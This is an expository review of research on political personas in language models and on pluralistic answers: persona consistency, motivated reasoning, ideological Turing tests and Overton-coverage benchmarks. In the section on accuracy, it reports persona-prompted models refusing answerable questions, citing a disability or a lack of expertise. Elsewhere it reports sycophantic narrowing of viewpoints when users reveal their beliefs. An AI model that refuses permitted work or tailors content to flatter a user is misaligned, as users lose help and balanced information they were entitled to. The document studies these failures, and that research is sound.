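People are inconsistent too. Suchecki and Florès cite a theory by the political scientists John Zaller and Stanley Feldman, in which a survey answer averages whatever considerations come to mind at that moment. Someone who has just read about a flood may worry more about the climate than they did last week. Other researchers attribute much of the apparent change in people's answers to imprecise questions. In the ten-day survey, people with weak party ties answered no less reliably than strong partisans, so they do hold opinions, though these may not fit together neatly.

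Personas often give answers that fit together too neatly and take a stance that fades as the conversation goes on. A simulated person should therefore be about as consistent as real people are, not as consistent as a model can be. In a simulated panel, opinions can change too much over time. The noisy personas in *Latent-Predisposition Personas* showed about twice as much opinion change over ten days as the real participants. Too much coherence is a problem in any synthetic sample because people with unusual combinations of views disappear from it.

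The cause of a change matters as much as its frequency. A persona may reasonably change its views when given new evidence, but it shouldn't change them because a question is written as computer code, since that wouldn't change a person's views. *Toward Robust Personalized Alignment for LLMs* (2026) builds this distinction into a test called PERSIST. The conversation first establishes facts about a user, then adds passing moods and ambiguous remarks, and finally challenges those facts. A model passes if it revises its picture of the user only when the evidence justifies it and asks for clarification when the evidence is unclear.

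How much a persona's opinions should change during a conversation depends on what the persona is for. A simulated voter should sometimes be persuaded, because real voters sometimes are. A chatbot asked to defend a conservative position throughout a practice debate should hold that position even against an argument that would persuade many conservatives.

To judge a simulated voter's consistency, a researcher would have to know how often real people change their minds in the same conversation, which the drift studies did not measure. A persona that matched that rate could still change its mind at the wrong moments, since GPT-4o could not reliably predict whose views on healthcare would change in the MIT interviews.

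## Can a model reason from a viewpoint as well as choose its answers?

For a simulated voter to change its opinions when the real voter would, its opinions must depend on the same things as the real voter's. Survey tests can't show whether they do, because they record only which option a model chose.

### An option and the reasons for it

Pew asks whether the government should provide more assistance to people in need, should provide less, or is providing about the right amount. A model with a liberal persona will probably choose "more" and may add that such programmes are crucial for people who are struggling. To do both, it only needs to associate the word "liberal" with support for government assistance.

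Liberals who have thought about the question have more than an answer to it. They hold premises, perhaps that most people who need help have had low pay or bad luck. They weigh competing aims, such as preventing hardship and keeping taxes down. They also make exceptions, and might oppose a farm subsidy that goes mainly to rich landowners.

Suppose a city proposes to replace cash payments with guaranteed jobs. Some liberals would welcome the jobs, while others would object to making help conditional on work. The label "liberal" isn't enough to tell which view a person would take, because both the payments and the jobs are government assistance. To predict the person's answer to this new question, a model would need to know their premises and how much weight they give each one.

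### Does written reasoning help a model follow a viewpoint?

Developers often have a model write out its reasoning before it answers, which is called chain of thought. *Exploring Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Steerable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhang, McKeown and Muresan, 2025) tested whether this helps a model follow an assigned viewpoint. On the OpinionQA dataset, the model had to pick the most common answer in a group, such as liberals. On a second dataset, Value Kaleidoscope, it had to decide how a value bears on an action, for example whether the right to life and wellbeing supports stealing food to feed orphans, opposes it, or does neither.

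The researchers prepared Llama 3 8B in several ways. In the simplest, they only prompted it to reason step by step. They also trained some versions on the correct answers alone and others on answers with explanations written by people or GPT-4.1 Mini. Finally, they used reinforcement learning, in which the model wrote its own reasoning and received a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one.

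The next step was to check whether the reasoning supported the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet read the reasoning without seeing the assigned viewpoint and predicted which answer the model had given. The table shows the results for OpinionQA.

| Method | Correct answers | Reasoning matches answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, prompt only | 53.5% | 79.1% |
| Llama 3 8B, trained on answers alone | 67.7% | |
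| Llama 3 8B, trained on GPT-4.1 Mini's explanations | 65.8% | 94.6% |
| Llama 3 8B, reinforcement learning | 72.3% | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1, prompt only | 66.3% | 95.7% |

Reinforcement learning also did best on Value Kaleidoscope, with 81.1% correct. Training on people's explanations gave 78.7%, and training on answers alone gave 77.1%.

These scores don't show that the reasoning itself helps. GPT-4.1 Mini's explanations made the model slightly less accurate than answers alone did. Reinforcement learning worked better, but it also lets the model attempt each training question several times, which may account for the gain. A fairer comparison would use reinforcement learning on a model that answers without reasoning first. Because the correct answer on OpinionQA is the group's most common one, a model could earn every reward by learning poll results.

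On OpinionQA, the most accurate method produced the reasoning that fitted its answers least well. Zhang and colleagues read 20 of the mismatched explanations from Value Kaleidoscope and found that all considered more than one perspective, with phrases such as "on the other hand". They take this as a sign that the training encourages pluralistic reasoning, but it is less clearly a success for a model meant to follow one viewpoint. The check can't distinguish the reservations a liberal might have about government assistance from a general habit of hedging.

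### Do personas weigh evidence as people do?

People sometimes judge evidence by whether it supports a conclusion they want to reach, which psychologists call motivated reasoning. A voter might back an energy bill because their party proposed it, and then find the arguments for it stronger than they otherwise would. A model that faithfully adopts that voter's persona should make the same kind of error.

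Dash and colleagues reported in 2025 that models with personas show human-like motivated reasoning. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (Pate, He and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict them. It repeated four political experiments with ten models, mostly without personas. In one of the original experiments, people who read about a 2007 energy law moved toward their party's position when they expected to have to justify their party affiliation, but not when they expected to have to justify their opinion. In another, people's opinions and their ratings of arguments followed party lines only when they read that the parties were far apart on the issue.

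Pate and colleagues compared the models' average answers with people's across the conditions of each experiment. They used Kendall's tau, which measures how closely the order of two sets of results agrees. If there are no ties, tau is the share of pairs of conditions that the model puts in the same order as people do, minus the share it puts in the opposite order. Four conditions make six pairs, so if the model orders four pairs as people do and reverses the other two, tau is 4/6 − 2/6 = 0.33.

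Some models declined to answer so often that the researchers excluded them from some experiments. Only three of the correlations in the remaining 22 comparisons of opinions were significant, and the highest was 0.53.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Dash and colleagues gave their models identities, including political affiliations. Most of the models in the replication had none, so they had no assigned party to favor in their reasoning. Pate and colleagues themselves suggest that any motivations a model shows may depend heavily on its persona.

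But this can't be the whole explanation, because Pate and colleagues also ran one of the experiments, on fracking and carbon nanotubes, with personas that included party, ideology and interest in politics. The personas changed the answers but did not make them match people's, and every correlation was below 0.24. That experiment manipulated doubts about scientific evidence, though, not party endorsements. The party experiments would test partisan personas better, but they did not run those with personas.

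The studies may also have detected different things. A persona can bias a model's judgments without the bias varying by situation as it does in people. For example, a Republican persona that always rates Republican arguments highly would look biased in a simple comparison with a Democratic one, but it would not match people who favor their party's arguments only when the parties are far apart.

Without a persona, models seem to follow the arguments they are given. In *Echoes of Agreement* (2025), they tended to agree more with a claim after reading arguments for it and less after reading arguments against it. Their answers changed easily on some claims, such as that national pride is foolish because nobody chooses their country of birth, but hardly changed on others, such as that accepting discipline is the most important thing for children to learn.

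Asking a model to write out its reasons can make its answers more consistent with each other, but that doesn't mean it reasons like a partisan. When Pate and colleagues asked for reasons, most models' opinions fitted their own ratings of the arguments better. In the experiment on oil drilling and immigration, the correlation between GPT-4o mini's opinions and its ratings rose from 0.53 to 0.79, the same as people's. Yet overall, the opinions came no closer to people's.

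People's reasons also include motives that models handle badly. *MotiveBench* (Yong, Lian and colleagues, 2025) gave seven families of models 600 questions about why people act as they do. Even the most advanced models had trouble with love and belonging, and they tended to portray people as too rational and idealistic. Party loyalty is partly a matter of belonging, so this weakness could be one reason models fail to reproduce partisan judgments.

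### Would people who hold the view accept the argument?

Another way to test reasoning is to ask people who hold a view whether an outsider has stated it well. In 2011, the economist Bryan Caplan proposed the ideological Turing test, in which someone tries to convince their opponents that they share the opponents' beliefs.

In *The Ideological Turing Test*, Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025) tested whether people could argue for a position they opposed. They asked 600 participants for three reasons for their own position on veganism, Covid-19 vaccines or Brexit, and three reasons an opponent might give. Another 1,200 people rated their agreement with the reasons from 1 to 7, without knowing who had written them. An opponent's attempt passed if people on the side it was meant to represent agreed with it at least as much as they agreed, on average, with reasons from their own side. About 54%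 passed on vaccines, 65% on Brexit and 71% on veganism.

The pass mark can be low when a group doesn't strongly agree with its own arguments. Non-vegans rated one another's reasons 4.49 on average, which the researchers rounded to a pass mark of 4 ("neither agree nor disagree"). Vegans imitating non-vegans reached that mark 71% of the time but received "agree" or "strongly agree" only 32% of the time.

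The test also rewards common reasons more than good ones. Brand and colleagues intended this, because they wanted to know whether people understand what their opponents think. Experimental History's *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test* describes a test in which supporters of each party wrote as if they supported the other. Both sides then tried to spot the impostors, and impostors from both parties could pass.

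A model could take the same test if researchers mixed its reasons with those of real adherents. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) came close to this in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*. They had GPT-5.4 answer questions on 20 disputed issues, such as abortion and gun control, from the perspective of one side. Participants rated their agreement with the statement "I approve of this AI response". A score of 0.75 corresponds to "agree" and 0.5 to a neutral answer.

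| Participants | Answer from a conservative perspective | Answer from a liberal perspective |
|---|---|---|
| On the conservative side of the issue | 0.74 | 0.47 |
| On the liberal side of the issue | 0.48 | 0.75 |

People generally approved of the model's case for their own side. But the study had no human-written answers for comparison, and people can approve of an answer that doesn't reflect their own reasoning. A gun owner who values hunting with his children might approve of a clear essay on the Second Amendment that never mentions hunting. Across all kinds of answers, a common complaint about the lowest-rated ones was that they used generic talking points.

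Other studies measure qualities that are easy to confuse with this one:

- **Sounding human.** In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time when it had a persona prompt, and much less often without one.
- **Sounding authentic.** PsyPost's *Voters find AI generated debate answers more authentic than real political speech* reports on a study in which participants rated impersonations of public figures for authenticity, coherence and relevance.
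- **Being persuasive.** Tappin and Tsakiris (2025) had GPT-4 write persuasive messages in the language of American political parties. In an experiment with 4,955 people, these were not significantly more persuasive than its messages without the role.

An argument can do well on all three without being one that supporters of the view would make.

People seem to notice that humans and models argue differently. Stanford University (2025) describes research in which people read persuasive messages without knowing who wrote them. They said the human messages were persuasive because of stories and personal experience, and the models' messages because of logic and clearly presented facts.

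### The arguments a persona leaves out

Public comments on American regulations allow a closer comparison of arguments. Before adopting a rule, a federal agency usually publishes a proposal and invites anyone to comment. Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026), in *DOCKET*, collected 42.3 million such comments. They then asked five models how the proposals in 558 cases should change, with and without personas for seven kinds of commenter, including industry groups and labour unions.

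Between 18% and 33% of the models' claims matched a real commenter's, depending on the model and the prompt. Their style and their broad lines of argument, such as an appeal to what a law was meant to achieve, matched 65–82% of the time. Part of this gap must arise because a broad line of argument is easier to match than a specific claim. A new human commenter would also make some points that nobody else had made, so 100% isn't a realistic target.

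Still, GPT-5-mini's claims differed from people's in ways that new points alone can't explain.

| Share of claims | GPT-5-mini | People |
|---|---|---|
| Recommend modifying the proposal | 85.9% | 43.8% |
| Oppose the proposal | 5.1% | 30.4% |
| Argue about procedure | 60.3% | 15.7% |
| Argue about what is right | 4.5% | 26.6% |
| Argue from experience | 0.8% | 5.8% |

Personas changed the share of the models' claims that matched a claim people had made by at most 2.2 percentage points. With personas, the models covered 12 to 27 percentage points more of the claims people had made, but mostly because they wrote several times as many claims. Spangher and colleagues conclude that a persona changes a model's stance much more than it changes which real arguments the model makes.

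For example, about three quarters of labour unions' claims concerned safety, compared with 6% of the models' claims. When a model and a union addressed the same point, most models disagreed with the union more often than with any other group, and prompting them to argue like a labour advocate did not close the gap. Other human commenters also tended to disagree with the unions, though less than the models did. If a model given a union persona supports the union's position but leaves out the danger to workers, it has not reproduced the union's reasoning.

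### Keeping a persona's beliefs apart from the facts

Reasoning from someone else's viewpoint sometimes requires reasoning from a false belief. Psychologists test this in children with a story. Anna puts a toy in a box and leaves, and Ben moves the toy to a basket. A child who understands that Anna's belief is now false will say she will look in the box.

Political opinions include many beliefs of this kind, especially about opponents. *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* (2025) sets out a test based on surveys of what American partisans believe about each other. One survey asks how willing each party's members would be to undermine democracy for their party's benefit. Suppose Republicans rate their own party's willingness at 20 out of 100 and Democrats rate it at 60, a gap of 40 points. If a model gave 20 under both personas, its Democratic persona might be closer to the truth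 but would misrepresent what Democrats believe. The test therefore compares the gap between personas with the gap between real partisans.

A persona must also be able to judge an argument separately from its conclusion, which models have trouble doing even in their default role. In *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge* (2026), models grading arguments scored a bare assertion of a view they shared higher than a well-made argument against it. They usually identified the assertion as weak but inflated its score anyway. Training a model on a fictional character reproduced the bias, so a persona's opinions might similarly distort its grading.

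A model's own position seems to affect how it writes arguments less than how it judges them. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment* (2025) had four models argue for and against positions they already favoured. The models were more persuasive when they argued for their own position, but a judge tended to find their arguments for the other side clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence. A model that leans liberal by default can therefore still write a competent conservative argument.

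There is little direct evidence on whether a model playing a persona keeps the persona's opinions separate from the facts. Kozlowski and colleagues found that political personas shift the scores of a truth probe, which gives some reason to doubt that it does. A direct test would be to ask a model in role whether crime is rising, then ask it out of role what the statistics show. A model that kept the two separate would give the partisan's belief first and the correct figure second, and neither answer would affect the other.

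### What personas do to accuracy

A persona should change a model's premises without making it worse at chemistry, for example, but early chatbots often did get worse. Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Runs Deep*, gave four models 19 personas and tested them on 24 sets of questions in subjects such as mathematics, law and medicine. When asked directly, ChatGPT-3.5 answered that disability does not affect mathematical ability. But it scored 33% lower on average with the persona of a physically disabled person than with that of an able-bodied person. In 58% of its errors with the disabled persona, it declined to answer, often citing the disability.

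The prompts may have encouraged this, since one of them included an instruction to mirror the persona's "knowledge and abilities", but a disability gives no reason to expect worse mathematics. Instructions to avoid stereotypes didn't solve the problem. GPT-4-Turbo did better, but its accuracy still dropped significantly on at least one set of questions for 42% of the personas.

*Playing Pretend*, a Wharton School report by Basil, Shapiro and colleagues (2025), tested expert personas, which AI companies have recommended. The researchers gave six models difficult questions in science, engineering and law, asking each question 25 times under every prompt. Telling a model that it was a world-class expert did not reliably make it more accurate, even when the expertise matched the question.

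There were exceptions. Five expert personas modestly improved Gemini 2.0 Flash's results on one of the two tests, but not those of the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash. The persona of a young child who "sometimes mixes things up" raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy on the other test by almost 10 percentage points. Basil and colleagues treat these gains as quirks of particular models. With so many comparisons, a few may also be due to chance.

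Personas with little knowledge, such as a toddler, often lowered accuracy, which fits the role. A persona with expertise in the wrong field could be worse than no expert persona. When Gemini 2.5 Flash had the persona of an expert in another field, it refused to answer a question in about 11 of 25 attempts on average, usually on the grounds that it lacked the expertise.

These results matter for opinion questions that depend on facts. If a persona makes a model miscalculate the cost of a welfare programme, the model's opinion may change because of the mistake rather than the persona's values. Researchers can check for this by asking each persona factual questions on the same subject.

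### Telling reasoning from fluent imitation

Fluent debate is poor evidence of reasoning. In *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* (2026), models kept up coherent debates and changed people's minds, but could not show that they understood how good an argument was or whether it had supporting premises.

A coherent set of positions is also weak evidence that a model is reasoning from a viewpoint. In *Can Machines Philosophize?*, Pizzochero and Dellaferrera (2025) gave a model personas based on more than 500 physicists and philosophers of science and asked about scientific realism, roughly the view that science describes the world as it is. On average, the personas' views were close to those of the people, though somewhat less realist. The personas' positions were also more coherent than the people's, even though many of the people were professional philosophers.

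A model's written explanation also doesn't have to reflect how it arrived at its answer. When GPT-4.1 Mini got a training question wrong, Zhang and colleagues gave it the correct answer and asked for a justification. After they included these justifications in Llama's training, Llama's reasoning matched its answers about 95% of the time on OpinionQA. A model can therefore write reasons that lead to an answer it got from somewhere else. People also look for arguments to support what they already think, so an after-the-fact justification may even be faithful to the person whose viewpoint the model is given, but it isn't evidence of how the model chose its answer.

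Aldahoul and colleagues use the word "ideology" only for stable patterns in models' answers, without claiming that models have beliefs. We can likewise treat reasoning from a viewpoint as a pattern in how answers change when the premises change. For example, researchers could ask a liberal persona whether an assistance programme should grow, then tell it that the programme leaves most recipients worse off after five years and ask again. They could do the same with real liberals and compare how much the answers change. A model that had learned only the usual liberal answer would probably change its answer less than real liberals do, while one that agrees with any argument would change it more.

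Researchers can test whether the written reasons affect the answer by editing them. Suppose they replace the persona's case for more assistance with a case for less and let the model continue. If it still answers "more", the written reasons did not determine the answer. If it switches to "less", they had some effect, but the model may simply have followed the last argument it was given. Running the same edit under a conservative persona and with no persona would help show whether it did, because a model that follows any argument should switch in all three cases.

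## Can a single answer represent several viewpoints fairly?

Most people who ask a chatbot about gun control assign no persona, and each of them reads a single answer. To serve people who disagree, that answer has to include their different views, which is the aim of Overton pluralism. Post-training may help, even though it makes a model's answers more alike. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* reports that an assistant's longer answer tends to cover the content of several separate answers from its base model, so some of the variety lost across answers is kept within a single one.

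### Coverage and validity

An answer can fail by leaving out views that people hold or by presenting views that nobody holds. Coverage is the share of people's viewpoints that appear in the answer. Validity is the share of the viewpoints in the answer that people hold.

Suppose a city's residents hold four views on car-free streets, and a model's answer presents five.

| View | Residents who hold it | In the model's answer |
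|---|---|---|
| Expand them broadly | 45% | Yes |
| Expand them with exemptions | 25% | Yes |
| Keep current access | 20% | Yes |
| Reopen them to cars | 10% | No |
| Ban private cars from the whole city | 0% | Yes |
| Admit only self-driving cars | 0% | Yes |

The answer includes three of the residents' four views, so its coverage is 3/4 = 0.75. Residents hold three of the five views it presents, so its validity is 3/5 = 0.6. Dropping the two invented views would raise validity to 1 and leave coverage unchanged. If the model instead added 20 views, including the residents' fourth view, reopening the streets, coverage would rise to 1 but validity would fall to 4/25 = 0.16.

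Coverage can also weight each view by the share of people who hold it. Since 90% of residents hold one of the three views in the answer, its weighted coverage is 0.9.

### Asking people whether an answer represents them

Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, measured coverage with 1,208 Americans and 60 questions on subjects such as gun control, religion and parenting. Each participant wrote a short opinion on each of three questions. They then read eight models' answers to each question and rated from 1 to 5 how fully each answer represented their perspective. Finally, they voted "agree", "disagree" or "neutral" on at least ten statements by other participants.

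The researchers used these votes to group participants by viewpoint, putting people who agreed with the same statements together even if they explained themselves in different words. On average, participants approved of 85% of the statements from their own group and 49% of those from other groups, so the groups seem to reflect real disagreements.

A model covers a viewpoint if the people who hold that viewpoint rate the model's answer at least 4 ("mostly represented") on average. The OvertonScore is the share of viewpoints covered, averaged over all the questions. On gun control, for example, there were six viewpoints. OpenAI's o4-mini covered two of them, a call for stricter laws (61% of participants) and a mixed position (5%). Its coverage was 2/6 = 0.33, and its coverage weighted by each viewpoint's share of participants was 0.66. The other seven models covered none.

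After adjustment for question difficulty, the eight models scored between 0.35 and 0.42. If a viewpoint counted as covered when any of the models covered it, the score would still be only 0.69. The average weighted score was 0.48, below the 0.52 that a model would get by covering only the largest group on every question. The models therefore often failed to satisfy even the people with the most common view. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that ratings vary more within large groups, which makes an average rating of 4 harder to reach.

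The ranking also depended on the subject. DeepSeek V3 had the highest score overall but the lowest on the 15 political questions. On those questions o4-mini came first, though it was among the weakest on everyday values.

### Why models that seemed neutral scored lower

For seven of the models, Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared coverage on the political questions with an earlier study in which people judged how slanted the models' answers were. Models that seemed more neutral tended to cover fewer viewpoints (correlation −0.41). The researchers suggest that a model can seem neutral by giving a generic centrist answer that leaves out minority views, while a model that presents several views may seem biased when people compare it with another model.

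With only seven models, a correlation this strong would arise by chance more than a third of the time. The results for o4-mini, one of the more slanted models in the earlier study, also suggest another explanation. On climate policy, it covered one of four viewpoints, the support for regulation shared by about 80% of participants. Three other models covered none. An answer that plainly takes the majority's side can satisfy the majority, whereas a cautious answer may leave every group feeling only partly represented. Neutral answers could then score lower even if they mentioned as many views.

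### Training a model to give several viewpoints

In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) trained small models to include several viewpoints without being asked. They started from a dataset of everyday situations, each with a list of relevant values, rights and duties. A language model generated these lists, and people reviewed them.

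The small models first learned from examples to list perspectives and then summarise them in prose. Next, each model wrote several answers to the same situation. A program compared the perspectives in each answer with the reference list and gave the answer a reward of up to 1.5 for coverage, 0.3 for avoiding repetition and 0.2 for the right format. Training made the answers with above-average rewards more likely.

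Several sentences in an answer may resemble the same reference perspective, which complicates counting how many perspectives the answer covers. The program therefore matches a sentence in the answer to a reference sentence only if each is the other's closest remaining match and the two are similar enough. It then removes both, so an answer can't get credit twice for one reference.

Without the reward for avoiding repetition, answers kept growing longer during training, and the share of distinct perspectives fell from about 98% to 91% on situations with five references. Coverage hardly changed.

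The reward does not measure validity, so the model loses no reward for a perspective that matches no reference, as long as it differs from the others. In one example, a trained model lists ten perspectives on whether to play video games when there is no work to do, including a right to privacy and a duty to contribute to society. People may well have approved such items for the reference lists, but approving a consideration that a model proposed is weaker evidence than raising it themselves.

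On their own test set, Fu and colleagues scored how strongly an answer implied each reference perspective. The trained Qwen 3 8B scored 47.2. When prompted to give several perspectives, the untrained version scored 27.3 and GPT-5.4 scored 39.2. This prompted baseline is weak because the prompt asked for angles on a subject, such as historical, technical and economic viewpoints, rather than positions that people take on it.

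The researchers also tested the models on Poole-Dayan's 60 questions, with Gemini 2.5 Flash predicting how participants would rate each answer.

| Model | Prompted for several perspectives | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.295 | 0.342 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.326 | 0.359 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.394 | 0.424 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.337 | 0.428 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.441 | |

Training helped all four small models, but GPT-5.4 did best on this test. The trained models' lead on the first test may therefore come partly from learning the kind of perspective that test's reference lists contain.

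### Changing the question changes the winner

Fu and colleagues replaced the benchmark's original instructions for the AI judge. Under the original instructions, the judge decides whether a particular user would feel that the whole answer represents their view, which Fu and colleagues argue favours answers that take one side. Under the new instructions, the judge decides whether the answer contains at least one clear perspective that matches the user's, and must not mark an answer down merely for including other perspectives.

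If four groups hold four different views, an answer that argues for the first group's view represents the groups much less fairly than one that gives each view a clear paragraph.

| | Does the whole answer represent you? | Does it contain your view? |
|---|---|---|
| One-sided answer | Ratings of 5, 1, 1, 1; coverage 0.25 | Ratings of 5, 1, 1, 1; coverage 0.25 |
| Four-view answer | Ratings of 3, 3, 3, 3; coverage 0 | Ratings of 4, 4, 4, 4; coverage 1 |

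The one-sided answer does better under the first question and much worse under the second. The objection is therefore serious, and it fits what happened with o4-mini on climate policy. But it does not show that the human participants misjudged balanced answers. They rated how much an answer represented their perspective, and some may have taken "represented" to mean "included".

Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the new instructions measure something different from the earlier ones. The scores in their table can be compared with one another, but not with the human scores of 0.35 to 0.42. A rise from 0.39 to 0.44 could come from a better model or an easier question. Scoring the same answers under both sets of instructions, and asking people both questions, would separate these two explanations.

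AI judges may also be unreliable under either set of instructions. Poole-Dayan and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.88 between model scores based on human ratings and scores based on predictions by Gemini 2.5 Pro. But they replaced the human ratings for only one model at a time and kept them for the other seven. If we rank all eight by their predicted scores on the political questions, the correlation with the human ranking is only about 0.26. The largest difference is for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which ranks first by predicted scores and seventh by human ratings.

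*Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* introduces PluralEval, which doesn't rely on asking people whether they feel represented. It breaks real online discussions into claims and checks how many of them a model's answer covers. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) explains that PluralEval groups similar opinions and has a model judge which groups the answer expresses. In this test, coverage fell when users revealed their own beliefs, so the people who most need to see other views may be shown fewer of them. The researchers attribute the drop to sycophancy.

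### Mentioning a view and giving it weight

An answer can cover every view and still treat some unfairly, for example by mentioning an objection in one sentence and not accounting for it in the conclusion. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) addresses part of this problem by measuring how prominent each topic is as well as whether it appears.

A medical study shows how much mentioning a value can differ from giving it weight in a decision. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) prepared 50 cases, each with two medically reasonable recommendations. In one case, a doctor must decide whether to keep a patient in hospital against their will during a psychiatric emergency, which would protect the patient from harm but override their autonomy. The study also covered two other values, justice and acting in the patient's interest. Twenty-five physicians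 each made one recommendation per case, and twelve models each made ten.

The models often acknowledged values on both sides but nearly always chose the same option. For the typical model, at least nine of the ten recommendations agreed in 82% of cases. The physicians were much more divided. In 24 of the 50 cases, no more than 70% of them chose the same option. The models' choices did not vary more in the cases that divided physicians most (average correlation −0.005).

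An answer that discusses both autonomy and safety would get full marks on a coverage test, even if the model recommends confinement every time. Taking a side isn't necessarily a fault, since the prompt required a recommendation and a patient may need one. Most of the models also had priorities within the range found among the physicians, so their advice would not be unusual coming from a single doctor. But everyone who consults the same model gets advice based on the same priorities, whereas doctors' priorities vary. Chandak and colleagues warn that a widely used model would spread its particular values in this way.

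### Even-handedness tests by AI companies

AI companies test how models answer requests from opposing political sides, which is narrower than testing whether a single answer covers several viewpoints. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. Each pair takes opposing sides of the same topic, such as a case for the Democrats' healthcare policies and a case for the Republicans'. The requests include essays, stories, jokes and questions about evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers.

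A pair of answers passes as even-handed if both engage with the request and offer similar depth and evidence. A pair with three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would do badly. The grader separately records refusals and whether each answer acknowledges opposing views.

| Model | Even-handed |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
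| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

The comparison was not entirely equal, because the Claude models had instructions to be even-handed in their system prompt, while GPT-5 and Gemini had no system prompt. Anthropic notes that system prompts can noticeably change the results.

The choice of grader matters too, though apparently less. GPT-5 agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 92% of pairs, while human graders in a similar test agreed with one another on 85%. But models can agree because they make the same mistakes. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* also reports an important disagreement: GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked.

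Paired prompts are good at detecting a double standard, such as a lively essay for one party and a reluctant one for the other, even if each essay looks acceptable alone. But the test compares two answers to two different users, so a high score doesn't show that either answer represents several viewpoints. Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in 46% of its answers and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 35%, although their scores for even-handedness were almost the same.

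The test also can't detect a view that neither prompt mentions. A pair of essays on the two parties' healthcare policies may leave out both the view that private health insurance should be abolished and the view that the government should stay out of healthcare altogether. Two equally weak essays could pass too. Anthropic wants Claude to describe each side's views in ways that side would recognise and support, but confirming that it does would take ratings from people who hold those views, as in the study by Stray and colleagues, rather than from a language model. The test mainly covers American politics, and only single replies to short prompts.

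Anthropic still includes a test of political even-handedness in the reports it publishes with new models, under "bias and integrity". In the report on Claude Opus 5, Anthropic says the model performs comparably to Claude Opus 4.8 on a set of evaluations that includes this category, but even-handedness could have changed without this broad summary showing it.

OpenAI has its own test for political bias, and Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-5 showed less bias than any earlier OpenAI model. That comparison doesn't show how much bias remains, and different tests may define bias differently. Anthropic says there is no agreed definition of political bias.

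### Which views deserve a place?

False balance means presenting views as equally well supported when they are not. A model trained only to cover many views will tend to do this, because each added view can raise its score.

Sorensen and colleagues' definition of a reasonable answer offers limited protection against false views, because a view can qualify just by being popular. If a quarter of the public believed that a vaccine causes an illness, that belief would count as reasonable even if large studies had ruled it out.

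An answer can cover this belief without giving it equal standing by reporting that many people hold it and explaining why the studies contradict it. But people who hold the belief would probably not rate such an answer 4 out of 5 for representing them, so its OvertonScore could be lower than if it had left the studies out. Whether people feel represented is a better test for disagreements about values, such as whether the state may ever execute someone, than for disputes that evidence can settle.

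The number of people who hold a view matters too. About 60 people answered each of Poole-Dayan's questions, and the benchmark's main score gives every viewpoint equal weight, however many people hold it.

| Question and model | Viewpoints covered | Participants who held them |
|---|---|---|
| Gay conversion therapy, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2 of 13 | 82% |
| Death penalty, DeepSeek R1 | 4 of 9 | 7% |

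On conversion therapy, Claude missed eleven viewpoints, which were held by 18% of participants, or about eleven people. Roughly one person per viewpoint is hardly a significant part of the population, yet a model would have to satisfy all of them to get a perfect score. On the death penalty, the main score rewards an answer that left more than 90% of participants without adequate representation.

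Weighting viewpoints by the number of people who hold them corrects both results, but it gives a model only a small penalty for ignoring minorities. A model would lose only 0.05 by leaving out a religious group that makes up 5% of the population, even on a question that affects that group most.

Small samples also make validity hard to judge. If 2% of the public holds a view, the chance that none of 60 randomly chosen people holds it is 0.98⁶⁰, or about 30%. The view could then look invented when it appears in an answer, even though 2% of adults in the United States is more than five million people.

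Someone therefore has to decide which views count. Poole-Dayan and colleagues leave that decision to a sample of Americans, while Fu and colleagues rely on a list that a model wrote and people checked. Anthropic wants Claude to represent several perspectives where there is no "empirical or moral consensus", and to remain factually accurate on every topic. This rule handles the vaccine example better than a rule based on popularity, but Anthropic still has to judge whether a consensus exists and whose agreement it requires.

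Moral consensus in particular depends on the population. Wu and Bodhwani's review found only four eligible works on Overton pluralism. All four used a general population as their reference, and none tested coverage separately for different countries or for groups within a country. An answer could therefore include every view common among Americans and still omit the view most people in another country hold.

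## How should these findings shape systems consulted by people who disagree?

A developer who wants a pluralistic system first has to decide how it should handle disagreement. Sorensen and colleagues' three aims (covering the range of views, following a stated view, and matching how common each view is in a population) call for different systems and different tests.

### An aim and a population

Wu and Bodhwani argue that a claim of pluralism has to name both an aim and the people who set the standard. Researchers can use a survey of Kenyan adults to check whether a chatbot gives each answer as often as Kenyan adults do, but they can't check a bare claim that it "is pluralistic". Wu and Bodhwani's review covers 70 works up to October 2026, of which 29 named both the aim and the people clearly enough to classify. Some of the 29 tested several combinations, so the classification has 38 entries.

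| Aim | General population | Countries and regions | Groups within a population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overton | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Steerable | 0 | 7 | 9 |
| Distributional | 3 | 10 | 5 |

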